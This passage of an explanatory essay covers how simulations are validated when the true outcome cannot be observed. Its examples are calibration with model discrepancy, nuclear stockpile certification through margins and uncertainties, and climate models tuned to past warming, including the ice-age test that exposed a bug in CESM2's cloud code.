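# Validating simulated people and AI agents when the truth cannot be observed

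## What it means to validate a simulation without the answer

A simulation is a computer program that imitates part of the world so that people can study the imitation instead. Engineers simulate reactors, hydrologists simulate rivers, and epidemiologists simulate outbreaks. Some simulations include people, such as agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow written rules and interact while the researcher observes the group's behavior. More recently, researchers have simulated individuals with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to predict text. An LLM can answer a survey or take part in an experiment as a person the researcher describes. Companies that build AI systems also test them on simulated users before release.

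The obvious way to check a simulation is to compare it with the ground truth, meaning the real-world outcome it should reproduce or predict, but this is often impossible. The outcome may not have happened yet, like the sea level in 2100. It may be a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under different conditions, like the deaths an epidemic would have caused if no government had closed schools. Or collecting the data would harm people, as it would if researchers exposed teenagers in crisis to a careless chatbot to measure how many were hurt.

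When nobody can observe the true answer, the evidence for a simulation has to be indirect. A simulation's target quantity is the result its user wants, and its observables are the things somebody can measure in the real system and compare with the output. A climate model's target may be the temperature eighty years from now, while its observables include the temperature over the last hundred and fifty years. It is hard to judge how much can be inferred about the target from a good match on the observables, and the answer depends on some distinctions that people blur in everyday speech.

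### The basic terms

Verification means checking that the program correctly carries out the model its authors intended. Validation means checking how well the model represents the real system for a stated use. In a program that computes a car's stopping distance, verification would catch a misplaced decimal point in the code, while validation would show that the formula is wrong for tyres on wet leaves, even if the code computes it correctly. Verification needs no facts about the outside world, so it is possible even when the real system cannot be observed. Most of the difficulty arises because validation does need such facts.

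The definition includes "for a stated use" because a model can be valid only for a particular question, not in general. A traffic model might work well for choosing where to paint a bus lane but badly for predicting how long an ambulance takes at rush hour. A simulation's context of use is the specific question it is meant to answer, together with the decision that depends on the answer. Credibility standards for medical models start from the context of use.

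Most models contain parameters, which are numbers that the modeller cannot measure directly. Calibration means choosing their values by comparing the model's output with observations. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes physical parameters, which have a scientific meaning outside the model, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make the model work. A held-out test compares the model's output with data that were not used to build or tune the model.

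Uncertainty quantification means working out how far errors in a model's inputs, parameters and structure could move its result. Specialists call uncertainty from chance aleatory and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter in a 2009 review of how American laboratories assess nuclear warheads, shows the difference with two contrived cases. In the first, sloppy manufacturing means that only 90 percent of devices work. In the second, the devices are identical, but the designers are unsure of some constant of nature, so they have 90 percent confidence that every device works and 10 percent that every device fails. Using two devices in the first case raises the chance of at least one success to 99 percent. In the second case it stays at 90 percent, because the devices either all work or all fail. More research could settle whether the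 devices in the second case work, but it wouldn't change the failure rate in the first.

### The observation equation

Statisticians tie these pieces together in one line:

observation = model output at the best parameters + model discrepancy + measurement error

In symbols, this is *z* = *f*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *e*, where *x* is the conditions, such as the date or the dose, *θ* is the best parameter values, *f* is the model's output, *δ* is the discrepancy and *e* is the instrument's error. The form goes back to Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan in 2001, and modellers in very different fields now use almost the same equation. For example, *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses it for particle collisions.

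Model discrepancy is the error that remains even at the best parameter values. It arises because modellers leave processes out, work at a coarser scale than in nature, and solve their equations approximately. An analyst who ignores this discrepancy treats the model as perfect. According to the *Discussion* page in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, this leads to over-fitting in calibration and then to overconfident predictions.

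O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows this with a toy example. A machine turns effort into work. The model is a straight line through zero, work = *β* times effort, and the true efficiency *β* is 0.65. The real machine loses a larger share of its work to friction as effort rises, so its output at effort *x* is 0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*). An analyst who doesn't know about the friction fits the straight line to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements the estimate of *β* is 0.562, give or take 0.029. With 91 it is 0.571, give or take 0.012. With infinitely many measurements the uncertainty disappears, but the estimate settles on 0.565 instead of the true 0.65.

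The fitted line still looks respectable where the data lie. O'Hagan's two formulas give these values:

| Effort | Real work | Fitted line | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | +0.09 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | +0.39 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | +4.80 |

Putting the discrepancy back into the equation is not enough by itself to determine *β*. At an effort of 4, the real machine delivers 2.17. If *β* is 0.65, the model gives 2.60 and the discrepancy must be −0.43. If *β* is 0.5, the model gives 2.00 and the discrepancy must be +0.17. Both combinations match the observation, and we can choose discrepancies in the same way at every other effort. O'Hagan concludes more generally that for any parameter value there is a discrepancy that makes the model match reality perfectly, and Li and Xiong make the same point about any discrepancy term without constraints on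 its shape.

Nobody can estimate the discrepancy *δ* for a quantity that nobody has measured, because the only direct way to find *δ* is to subtract the model's output from an observation. Without the observation, one equation contains two unknowns, the truth and the model's error about it. The analyst has to take a value of *δ* from somewhere else and assume that it still applies. This assumption is often safe between existing data points, because most physical quantities vary smoothly. In O'Hagan's example, with a flexible discrepancy term included, predictions at an effort of 1.5 improve as data accumulate, but predictions at an effort of 6 do not, because all the new data lie between 0 and 4. If the target is a different kind of quantity from the observables, such as what people do when the data record only what they answer, there may be no neighbouring point to take *δ* from.

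Knowledge from outside the data can fill some of the gap. O'Hagan gets better results once he assumes that friction causes no loss at zero effort and increasingly large losses as effort rises. Li and Xiong fix in advance the average discrepancy over chosen regions of the data, using zero where the analyst has no better idea. They calibrated a model of the mirrors used in chip-making machines and predicted how the mirrors respond at temperatures far above those in the calibration data, with much smaller errors than existing methods. The extrapolation succeeded, but the high-temperature response was available for comparison, so a bad assumption would have shown up. When the target can't be observed, the assumption can't be checked this way. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) finds that every calibration method requires the analyst to assume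 some form for the discrepancy in order to get accurate parameters.

### Tuning, equifinality and overfitting to observables

Tuning, which some writers call model-output-driven refinement, means changing a model in response to its own output until the output looks right. The resulting model may well be good, but its output is not independent evidence for it, because the modeller kept making changes until the output looked right. Climate modellers face this problem when they tune their models to match warming already observed.

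Equifinality means that different parameters or mechanisms fit the available observations equally well. For example, the same monthly electricity bill might result from an old refrigerator and little heating, or from a new refrigerator and more heating. A family can't tell which from the bill alone. They can pay the bill without knowing, but they need to know to estimate what a new refrigerator would save. Equifinality is a serious problem in river models, so hydrologists have developed formal methods for dealing with it. Iskauskas and colleagues warn that reporting a single best fit can hide quite different parameter sets that fit about as well, and that the stated uncertainty may then be too small when the model is applied to new conditions.

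Overfitting to observables means improving the match to what people can measure without improving the target quantity, or even while making it worse. A driving school that drills its pupils on the examiner's usual routes will raise its pass rate, but its pupils will drive no better elsewhere. If the drilling replaces some of their motorway practice, they will drive worse. Someone who sees only the pass rate will conclude that the school has improved.

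### The case against "verified" models

In 1994 three American scholars argued that much of the language of model testing was illegitimate. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, had in mind models with public consequences, above all those meant to show that a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would stay safe. They use "verify" in its dictionary sense of establishing that something is true, which is much stronger than the check on code described above. (For comparing a program with an exact mathematical solution they prefer the word "benchmarking".)

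They start from the logical point that a statement can be proved true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated terms can interfere. Suppose someone promises to stay home and work if it rains. It rains, but the person goes out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, and no list of exceptions would have completed it. Models of nature are open in the same way. A groundwater model needs the permeability of the rock in every cell of its grid, but drillers have measured it in only a few holes. According to a note in the article, measuring all of it would mean mining out the region.

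Comparing a model with data cannot establish that the model is true. Disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the main idea or in a supporting assumption. Oreskes and colleagues call agreement a worse dilemma, because other models could have produced the same output, and two mistakes may have cancelled each other out unnoticed. Inferring that a model is true because it matches the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, when a friend has promised to stay home if it rains, finding them at home does not prove that it is raining.

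They are just as critical of the usual remedy, which is to calibrate on one half of the data and test on the other. They write that in practice the model almost always does poorly on the second half and the modeller adjusts it again, so the test becomes more calibration. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy", meaning that the model fits because the modeller adjusted it to fit, and has to be adjusted again for each new batch of data. A held-out test avoids this problem only if the modeller does not adjust the model after seeing the result.

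On this view, models can only be partially confirmed, and the degree of confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful comparisons. The article also gives some evidence that this is a problem in practice. Hydrologists had checked the forecasts of groundwater models that once matched the historical record. In a review of five such studies, no model had predicted the future accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, and others had failed to foresee changes in it. Five studies from one field is a small sample, but the result is still hard to dismiss.

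The article divided modellers. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some colleagues considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and some held that a model can only be invalidated. The practical reply is that a model only has to be adequate for a purpose, not true. A bus timetable is wrong by a minute or two for nearly every journey, but it is still good enough for catching the bus. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had already made this argument about waste repositories in 1991, where the purpose was compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this takes for granted that the regulations are adequate, and asked who decides what counts as acceptable.

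The reply is stronger than Oreskes and colleagues allowed. Their logical argument applies to every empirical belief, including the belief that a particular bridge will hold, so it cannot help anyone choose between a model worth using and one that is not. Asking how large an error would change the decision does help, but when the target is unobservable, calling a model "adequate for this purpose" is a claim about an error that nobody can measure. The Sandia engineers thought it wasteful to test a model under conditions irrelevant to compliance, and feared that such tests would lead people to reject models that were good enough for the job. Oreskes and colleagues answered that success in varied conditions supports the ideas inside the model, and that failure shows where those ideas stop working. They seem right about targets that no one can observe, because tests under other conditions are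 the only tests available. Their article also extends its conclusion, in passing, to "many biological, economic, and artificial intelligence models".

### Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States faces this problem with its nuclear weapons. It stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after about 1,000 tests, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. The weapons have continued to age. Engineers can test a warhead's electronics on a bench, but parts of the nuclear explosive package work only at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. The directors of the three weapons laboratories must still state in writing every year whether the stockpile is safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. They rely on computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, records of the old tests and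 the judgement of weapon designers.

Politics could still change that. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, could not establish whether he meant explosions. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off an underground blast in Nevada to validate its models for detecting foreign tests, and specified that the explosive was chemical (NNSA, 2026).

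In 2001 the laboratories began to organise the yearly assessment around quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. Experts list the critical stages an exploding weapon must pass through. For each stage they estimate the margin, *M*, which is the lowest performance they expect minus the lowest that would still work. They then estimate the combined uncertainty, *U*, in those two numbers and divide *M* by *U*. Suppose a stage needs 10 units of energy and the simulation gives at least 16, so the margin is 6. If the 16 could be too high by 2 and the 10 too low by 1, the uncertainty is 3 and *M*/*U* is 2. Even with both errors, the stage would have 14 units and need 11. A ratio near 1 would mean that the errors could use up the whole margin.

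The National Academies explain the method with a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and a firing circuit that supplies 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the combined uncertainty, *U*, is 15, so the ratio is 3.3. Engineers can trust this ratio because they can fire many detonators and count the results. For the nuclear stages, the numbers come largely from simulation codes, and critics object that *U* is then a judgement presented as a measurement.

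Much evidence supports them. The laboratories' founding paper on the method said the margin must exceed the uncertainty "significantly" but, as GAO noted, never defined the word. Two of the laboratories calculated and combined uncertainties differently. The National Academies found no agreement on whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. In the example above, if the 3 is one standard deviation, a laboratory that reports two would write 6, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty would drop from 2 to 1 for the same weapon. The codes also contain four adjustable "knobs" that replace physics nobody fully understands, and users set them to match old test data. Analysts estimate much of the uncertainty by running the code many times with varied inputs, but they choose which inputs to vary and how far. These runs also cannot reveal a process that the code leaves out, so the resulting discrepancy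 remains unmeasured.

The laboratories told GAO that expert judgement would always be part of the method, and that writing down margins and uncertainties at least let other experts review that judgement. In its review, the National Research Council called the framework "sound and valuable". It found the ratio most useful for following one weapon over time, which makes sense because a constant error distorts a trend less than it distorts a single assessment. The Council saw no way to avoid relying heavily on experts when estimating how accurate a simulation will be for an experiment that no one has yet done. Many of those experts had formed their judgement by watching real tests, and they were retiring. The Council also accepted that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was sufficiently "close" to ones already tested, and it asked them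 to look for ways to measure closeness.

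## Climate models tuned to warming already observed

Weapons designers can compare their simulation codes with records of many test explosions, but climate modellers have only one episode of global warming to compare their models with, and they have all already seen the data. They are also trying to predict the climate at carbon dioxide levels far higher than any since people began measuring temperature.

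### Sensitivity, aerosols and the need for tuning

Modellers often sum up a climate model in one number, its equilibrium climate sensitivity. This is how much the average surface temperature would rise if carbon dioxide doubled and then stayed constant until the oceans had finished warming. Nobody can measure it on the real Earth, because carbon dioxide has not doubled and the deep ocean takes many centuries to adjust. An American panel estimated it in 1979 at 3 °C, give or take 1.5. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Transient sensitivity is how much the surface has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year. It is lower than the equilibrium figure because the ocean is still taking up heat.

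A forcing is anything that pushes the planet's energy balance up or down, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 3.7. Burning coal and oil also releases aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Their forcing is negative, and its size is very uncertain. Thermometers measure only the combined effect of greenhouse gases and aerosols.

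Modellers must tune a climate model before using it to study warming. Its grid cells are about 100 kilometres wide, too coarse for individual clouds, so modellers represent clouds by formulas with adjustable parameters. Small errors in these formulas matter because a small energy imbalance is enough to warm the planet. Between 2005 and 2015 the Earth took in only about 0.7 watts per square metre more than it gave off, and that kept the oceans warming. If a model's clouds let in one watt per square metre too much, the simulated planet would heat up without any added carbon dioxide. Modellers therefore adjust the parameters until the simulated climate holds steady at a realistic temperature.

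Few people object to that. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, describe something more contentious, which they did to the model of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. They also use the word tuning broadly, for any change "in some way guided by the model results", and even for a decision to leave something out because the output already looks right. (Rewording a language model's prompt until its simulated participants answer like people would count too.)

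### Different models with the same past

By the early 2000s most climate models reproduced the warming of the twentieth century well, although their sensitivities to forcing differed widely. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that the more sensitive models tended to use a smaller total forcing from human activity, which explained why they produced similar warming. The total forcing differed by a factor of two across models. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose assumed forcing varied threefold.

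A rough formula shows why this matters for the future:

warming = transient sensitivity × forcing / 3.7

It assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. Gregory and Forster (2008), in *Transient climate response estimated from radiative forcing and observed temperature change*, used a relationship of this kind to project the twenty-first century under one emissions scenario, and their results agreed with the range from full climate models. Suppose that greenhouse gases have so far contributed 3.0 watts per square metre, and that two modelling teams disagree about aerosols. The numbers are invented for illustration:

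| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transient sensitivity (°C) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Greenhouse gas forcing so far | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total forcing so far | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Past warming (°C) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warming at a future forcing of 6 (°C) | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Both models match past warming, but their projections of future warming differ by 1.7 °C. The two errors that could cancel in the past no longer cancel in the future because the mix of forcings changes. Aerosol cooling has roughly levelled off since the 1970s and clean-air rules should reduce it, while carbon dioxide keeps accumulating. This is equifinality, made harder because future warming depends mostly on the part of the model that the past constrains poorly. Mauritsen and Roeckner therefore call a reasonable match with past warming a necessary but insufficient test.

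The match can also hide an error that many models share. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, concluded that the average of the models they studied probably underestimated climate feedbacks over the twentieth century as a whole. Feedbacks are changes in clouds, ice and water vapour that amplify or damp warming once it has begun.

Kiehl's correlation could have arisen without modellers deliberately choosing their aerosols to match the observed warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner doubt that most centres did so deliberately, and point out that later models showed less sign of the correlation. But a team has more reason to look for missing aerosol effects when its model warms too much than when it already matches observations. The Hamburg institute left out the effects of aerosols on clouds for a long time, partly because its simulated warming looked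 reasonable without them.

In a survey of 23 modelling centres that Mauritsen and Roeckner cite, 35 percent said that twentieth-century warming was an important target during development, while 30 percent said they did not consider it at all. Developers at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States considered the temperature record when they tuned both aerosol forcing and sensitivity. A good match to observed warming is weaker evidence for a model that was tuned to it than for one that was not, and an outsider can tell whether a model was tuned this way only if its developers recorded what they did.

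### How the Hamburg team lowered its model's sensitivity

Mauritsen and Roeckner did write it down. Their institute's previous model had a sensitivity of 3.5 °C and warmed somewhat more over the twentieth century than the Earth did. After releasing it, the team found programming errors in its treatment of clouds and energy, and had corrected them by October 2013. The corrected model had a sensitivity of about 7 °C. As the simulated planet warmed, its low tropical clouds dissolved quickly and let in more sunlight, which warmed it further.

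Verification had made the model worse at reproducing the past. The team did not want to put the errors back, and at the time they had no adjustable aerosol cooling to offset the extra warming. They decided to lower the model's sensitivity to a target of 3 °C. When that proved difficult, they discussed rejecting any version above 4 °C. They would probably have rejected a version below 2 °C too, but none came out that low. Mauritsen and Roeckner say that the target reflected the team's collective experience in 2014, and that they had not worked out in depth how it related to past warming or to the Earth's true sensitivity.

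Tuning a model to a target requires measuring the target often, and the standard measurement is slow. Modellers first run the coupled ocean and atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of simulated years until they settle, which takes weeks or months of real time. Then they abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide, simulate another 150 years and extrapolate to the final temperature. The Hamburg team used a shortcut that finished overnight. They ran the atmosphere alone for ten simulated years over an ocean surface with fixed temperatures, and again over one that was 4 °C warmer everywhere. Comparing the two runs shows how much extra energy the planet sheds for each degree of warming. If it sheds half as much per degree, it must warm twice as much to shed the same surplus. The corrected model shed about half as much as its predecessor, so the team doubled the predecessor's 3.5 °C to get an estimate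 of 7 °C.

The team got a new estimate each morning, so they could see what each change did. The parameter with the largest effect was the rate at which rising air in shallow clouds mixes with the air around it. In an early test, they multiplied this rate by ten, which removed most of the increase in sensitivity. Other changes then pushed it back up to nearly 5 °C, and a full-length run gave 4.8 °C, confirming the shortcut's estimate. The team traced the parameters responsible and built another version, but its Arctic sea ice was too thin and too little rain fell on tropical land. The settings that fixed these problems tended to raise the sensitivity again. Adjusting another parameter, which affects the low sheets of cloud that form beneath a layer of warm air, finally allowed a compromise, and the finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C.

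The tuned model reproduces the observed warming very well. In a hundred simulations that differ only in their random weather variations, the average follows the long-term record closely, and the observed temperature only occasionally falls outside the range of the simulations. This match is unimpressive because the team spent months tuning the model to produce it. The team also did not constrain the individual cloud feedbacks, so these may differ from independent estimates even though their sum gives a suitable result.

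Mauritsen and Roeckner say that they aimed to match the temperature record and changed the model's sensitivity only as a means to do so. That was their motive, but anyone who later cites the model's 2.8 °C as support for a sensitivity near 3 °C is still partly citing the team's opinion in 2014. Other teams may have done the same without recording it. Mauritsen and Roeckner expected random variation in model development to produce a few very sensitive models, but the two generations of models before 2014 had fewer than they expected. There may simply have been too few models to produce any, but they suggest that teams may have discarded such versions, as their own team did. If so, the spread of published models understates how uncertain the modellers are.

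### Matching the shape of the record as well as its total

Teams could also have kept the sensitivity high and added aerosol cooling. Mauritsen and Roeckner tried this in a much simpler model, which has only an upper layer and a deep ocean but closely imitates the full one. For this kind of model, past warming is roughly

forcing / (energy shed per degree + heat passed to the deep ocean per degree)

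In the standard version, the two terms in the denominator are 1.65 and 0.96, totaling 2.61. In the version with a sensitivity of 7 °C, the 1.65 is reduced to 0.85, so the total is 1.81. The same forcing then produces 2.61 / 1.81 = 1.44 times as much warming. Raising the equilibrium sensitivity from under 3 °C to 7 °C therefore adds only 44 percent to the warming seen so far, because heat uptake by the deep ocean masks much of the difference. This makes past warming an imprecise measure of equilibrium sensitivity, even before anyone adjusts the aerosols.

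The sensitive version of the model warmed about 0.5 °C more than the real Earth. When Mauritsen and Roeckner strengthened the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre, the model again matched the total observed warming, but its temperatures were too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. This happened because aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse gases kept rising. Comparing a model with the whole temperature curve can therefore reveal a compensation that comparing only the total warming would miss.

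Measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance might not have distinguished the two versions either. Their imbalances in 2011 were 0.76 and 0.80 watts per square metre, and the observed figure of 0.71 ± 0.10 is compatible with both. Mauritsen and Roeckner also leave open one way that a very sensitive model could match the observed warming. If the ocean has so far warmed in a geographical pattern that holds temperatures down, high sensitivity could go undetected for a while.

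Two American models show the limits of using the shape of the temperature curve to check a model's sensitivity. The Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM), built by the US Department of Energy, and version 2 of the Community Earth System Model (CESM2), from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, are closely related. Golaz notes in *ECS > 5 K; a tale of two models* that both had sensitivities above 5 °C, yet CESM2 followed the temperature record much more accurately. The first version of E3SM had the cold dip that Mauritsen and Roeckner would have predicted. Its developers call this "pothole cooling", and *The Energy Exascale Earth System Model Version 3* (2026) reports that weaker aerosol forcing has helped to reduce it in the latest version. CESM2 had no such warning sign, so its sensitivity was either correct or wrong in a way that the temperature record of the past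 150 years could not reveal.

### The ice age as a held-out test

CESM2 improved on its predecessor by most of the usual checks. It matched many observations more closely and had more realistic clouds over the Southern Ocean. It also reproduced twentieth-century warming, partly because its developers had adjusted the interaction between aerosols and clouds to fit the temperature record. Earlier versions in the same family had climate sensitivities between 2 and 4 °C, and there were plausible physical reasons to expect that better clouds would raise the sensitivity.

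To find out whether the increase was real, researchers simulated the Last Glacial Maximum (LGM), the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air held 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, less than half of today's amount. Scientists estimate that the planet was about 6 °C colder than before industrialisation, based on proxies such as chemical traces in the shells of sea creatures that lived then. CESM2's developers had not tuned it to the ice age, so the simulation was a held-out test. It also tested the model on a change in climate several times larger than the warming since 1850.

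Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, found that CESM2 made the ice age too cold, with cooling of more than 11 °C. They concluded that the model's sensitivity was incompatible with the evidence from the ice age and that its projected future warming was probably too large. *High climate sensitivity in CMIP6 model not supported by paleoclimate* describes how CESM2 had also produced too much heat in simulations of the Early Eocene, a very hot period about 50 million years ago.

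A failed test does not show where the fault lies, as Oreskes and colleagues had warned. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022), in *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, narrowed down the fault by putting pieces of the older cloud code back into the new model one at a time. They used a coarser version to save computing time and ran each ice-age simulation for 100 model years. The default model was still cooling at the end, which helps explain why its figure below is smaller than 11 °C. The sensitivities come from runs with a simplified ocean.

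| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 years (°C) | Equilibrium sensitivity (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All the old cloud code | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Old turbulence and shallow clouds only | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Old droplet and ice physics only | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Old ice formation only | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New code without the ice limiter | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| New code without the limiter, shorter time steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

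Restoring the old turbulence code made almost no difference, but restoring the old code for either cloud droplets or ice formation brought the simulated ice age back to a believable temperature. This led the researchers to a limiter, a line of code that capped the number of ice crystals in a cloud. An earlier team had added it to stop the model from producing too many. Later developers introduced a better method of forming ice but did not update the cap to count the new sources of crystals, so a cloud could gain ice mass without gaining crystals. The crystals then grew too large and fell out of the cloud.

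The loss of ice affects sensitivity because ice clouds reflect less sunlight than clouds of liquid droplets. When the climate warms, some of the ice turns to liquid, the clouds brighten and the warming slows. In a model that starts with too little ice, this slowing is too weak. Mauritsen and Roeckner had used the same mechanism in Hamburg to lower their model's sensitivity by increasing the ice in its clouds.

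Deleting the limiter left clouds over the northern mid-latitudes with roughly ten times as many ice crystals as observed. The researchers fixed this by making the model recalculate its cloud physics every 75 seconds instead of every 600. After some small adjustments, they called the new version PaleoCalibr. Its sensitivity is 3.9 °C, compared with 5.3 °C for the original by the same method. It simulates about 1.1 °C of warming since 1850, which matches observations as well as the original did, so the temperature record over that period could not distinguish the faulty model from the repaired one.

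### How wrong CESM2 was depends on the question

*Is the High ECS in CESM2 Degrading Transient Climate Change Projections* (Duffy, Simpson and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and repaired versions of CESM2 and found that the model had not exaggerated this century's warming, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues expected in 2021. According to the summary in CESM's February 2026 newsletter, the repair does not change transient sensitivity or the simulated climate of the twentieth century and of the twenty-first under a high-emissions scenario. The versions differ only under more extreme changes, so Duffy and colleagues advise care with simulations that run past 2100.

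This limits how far the invented example of models A and B applies to CESM2, because those two models differed in transient sensitivity. It also casts some doubt on a 2022 suggestion by Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues that the two versions might agree about the past because the repaired one has both weaker greenhouse warming and weaker aerosol cooling. The aerosol effect on clouds is about 20 percent weaker in PaleoCalibr, but if both versions respond equally to rising carbon dioxide over this period, there is less difference in greenhouse warming for it to offset. The faulty limiter hardly matters to a city planning its drains for 2060, but the model containing it would give a seriously wrong estimate of the eventual effect of quadrupled carbon dioxide.

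### How much an ice age can settle

The ice age is a useful test only if the same processes control both its cooling and future warming. Among the versions of CESM2 in the 2022 experiments, those with a colder ice age also had a higher sensitivity, with a correlation of magnitude 0.93. This is encouraging, but these versions share most of their code. Another model could reproduce the ice age correctly for the wrong reasons, as models did with the twentieth century.

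The climate was also more sensitive to ice-age forcing than it is to carbon dioxide today. Sensitivity depends on where the sea surface warms or cools, and large ice sheets concentrated the cooling outside the tropics, where feedbacks amplify it. Estimating modern sensitivity directly from ice-age evidence therefore gives too high a figure. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024) corrects for this by combining reconstructed temperature patterns with atmospheric models. Ice-age evidence alone then gives a sensitivity of 2.4 °C, with a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between 1.7 and 3.5 °C. Adding other kinds of evidence gives 2.9 °C, with a two-thirds range of 2.4 to 3.5 °C.

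The correction does not explain the error in the original CESM2, whose ice-age simulation already included the ice sheets and was still several degrees too cold. The correction also relies on atmospheric models and on maps of ancient sea temperatures. These maps disagree with one another, especially in the Pacific, where data are scarce, and an error in them would affect both the estimate and its stated range.

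The repaired model's own success is also open to doubt. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues ran PaleoCalibr's ice-age simulation for 500 years and got a cooling of 6.7 °C, which they projected would reach about 7.3 °C once the climate settled. The proxy estimate they used was 5.6 °C, with a 95 percent range of 4.4 to 6.8, so they describe the result as marginally too cold. They also switched off the model's vegetation response, which would have added more than a degree of cooling and put the result clearly outside the range. They did this because the vegetation formulas were designed for today's climate and may not work in a much colder one with less carbon dioxide. They left out the cooling effect of ice-age dust as well.

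The ice age is no longer a held-out test for PaleoCalibr, because the researchers looked for changes that would make its simulated ice age warmer. The changes they found also have independent physical support, because the limiter was out of date and shorter time steps give a more accurate solution. That makes the repair much better than adjusting a parameter until the result fits. But the model's agreement with the ice age now shows little more than that the repair had its intended effect. Developers could guard against this by using one ancient climate during development and holding back another. For example, a model adjusted to the ice age could be tested on the warm Pliocene of about 3 million years ago.

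### The development of CESM3

The team building the next version, CESM3, is testing it on the ice age during development. In January 2025, before the model's release, Zhu (2025) reported in *CESM3 and Paleoclimate Working Group Updates* that its simulated ice age was much warmer than CESM2's and probably realistic, which supported the model's climate sensitivity. The run also had a weak Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, and the team was investigating why. Checking the ice age during development is sensible because it can expose a fault like the limiter before thousands of people use the model, but it means the ice age can no longer serve as a held-out test.

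The developers kept changing the model afterwards. They simulated the period since 1850 several times and compared each run with observed temperatures. Simpson (2026), in *The current performance of CESM3 development simulations*, describes the work between these runs as "Lots of tuning". One of two candidates from December 2025 lacked the warming of the late twentieth century. The team first suspected aerosol forcing, but it was very similar in both candidates, so they turned to spurious slow swings in the Southern Ocean. This is tuning in Mauritsen and Roeckner's broad sense, whatever the team eventually did about the swings, because the developers chose what to examine next based on the mismatch with past warming.

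*A New Set of Recipes for CESM3 for Near-Modern Paleoclimate Applications* (Zhu, February 2026) gave the new model's sensitivity as 3.7 °C and its planned release date as June. By May the developers considered the configuration "done" and were running the coupled model until it settled, according to CESM's *May 2026 Newsletter Issue* (2026). CESM now lists CESM3 as its latest release, and the CESM (2026) settings pages for version 3.0a date from 2 July. Zhu plans to use the model to simulate the ice age again, two warm periods between ice ages, and the Pliocene. The Pliocene will be the more informative of the two old tests that CESM2 failed, if the developers have not tuned CESM3 to it.

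## River models in which many parameter sets fit equally well

Climate modellers can offset higher sensitivity with stronger aerosol cooling because they have only one warming record to match. Hydrologists have far more data. Gauges have recorded the daily flow of many rivers for decades, so a hydrologist can fit a model to five years of flow and test it on the next five. Even so, very different parameter values often fit about equally well.

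A rainfall-runoff model takes daily rainfall and an estimate of how much water the air could evaporate, and computes the flow at a river gauge. Most such models treat the catchment, the land that drains to the gauge, as a few leaking tanks. In HYMOD, a small model that hydrologists often use to try out methods, rain first fills a soil store, and some of it evaporates. The overflow splits between a chain of fast tanks, which produce the floods, and one slow tank, which keeps the river running in dry weather. The model has five parameters: the size of the soil store, how unevenly storage is spread over the catchment, how the overflow is split, and the drainage rates of the fast and slow tanks. Hydrologists can't measure these parameters in the field because the tanks are a simplification, so they calibrate them against the recorded flow.

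### Two unknowns and one measurement

An even simpler model shows why this can fail:

flow = rainfall × *a* × *b*

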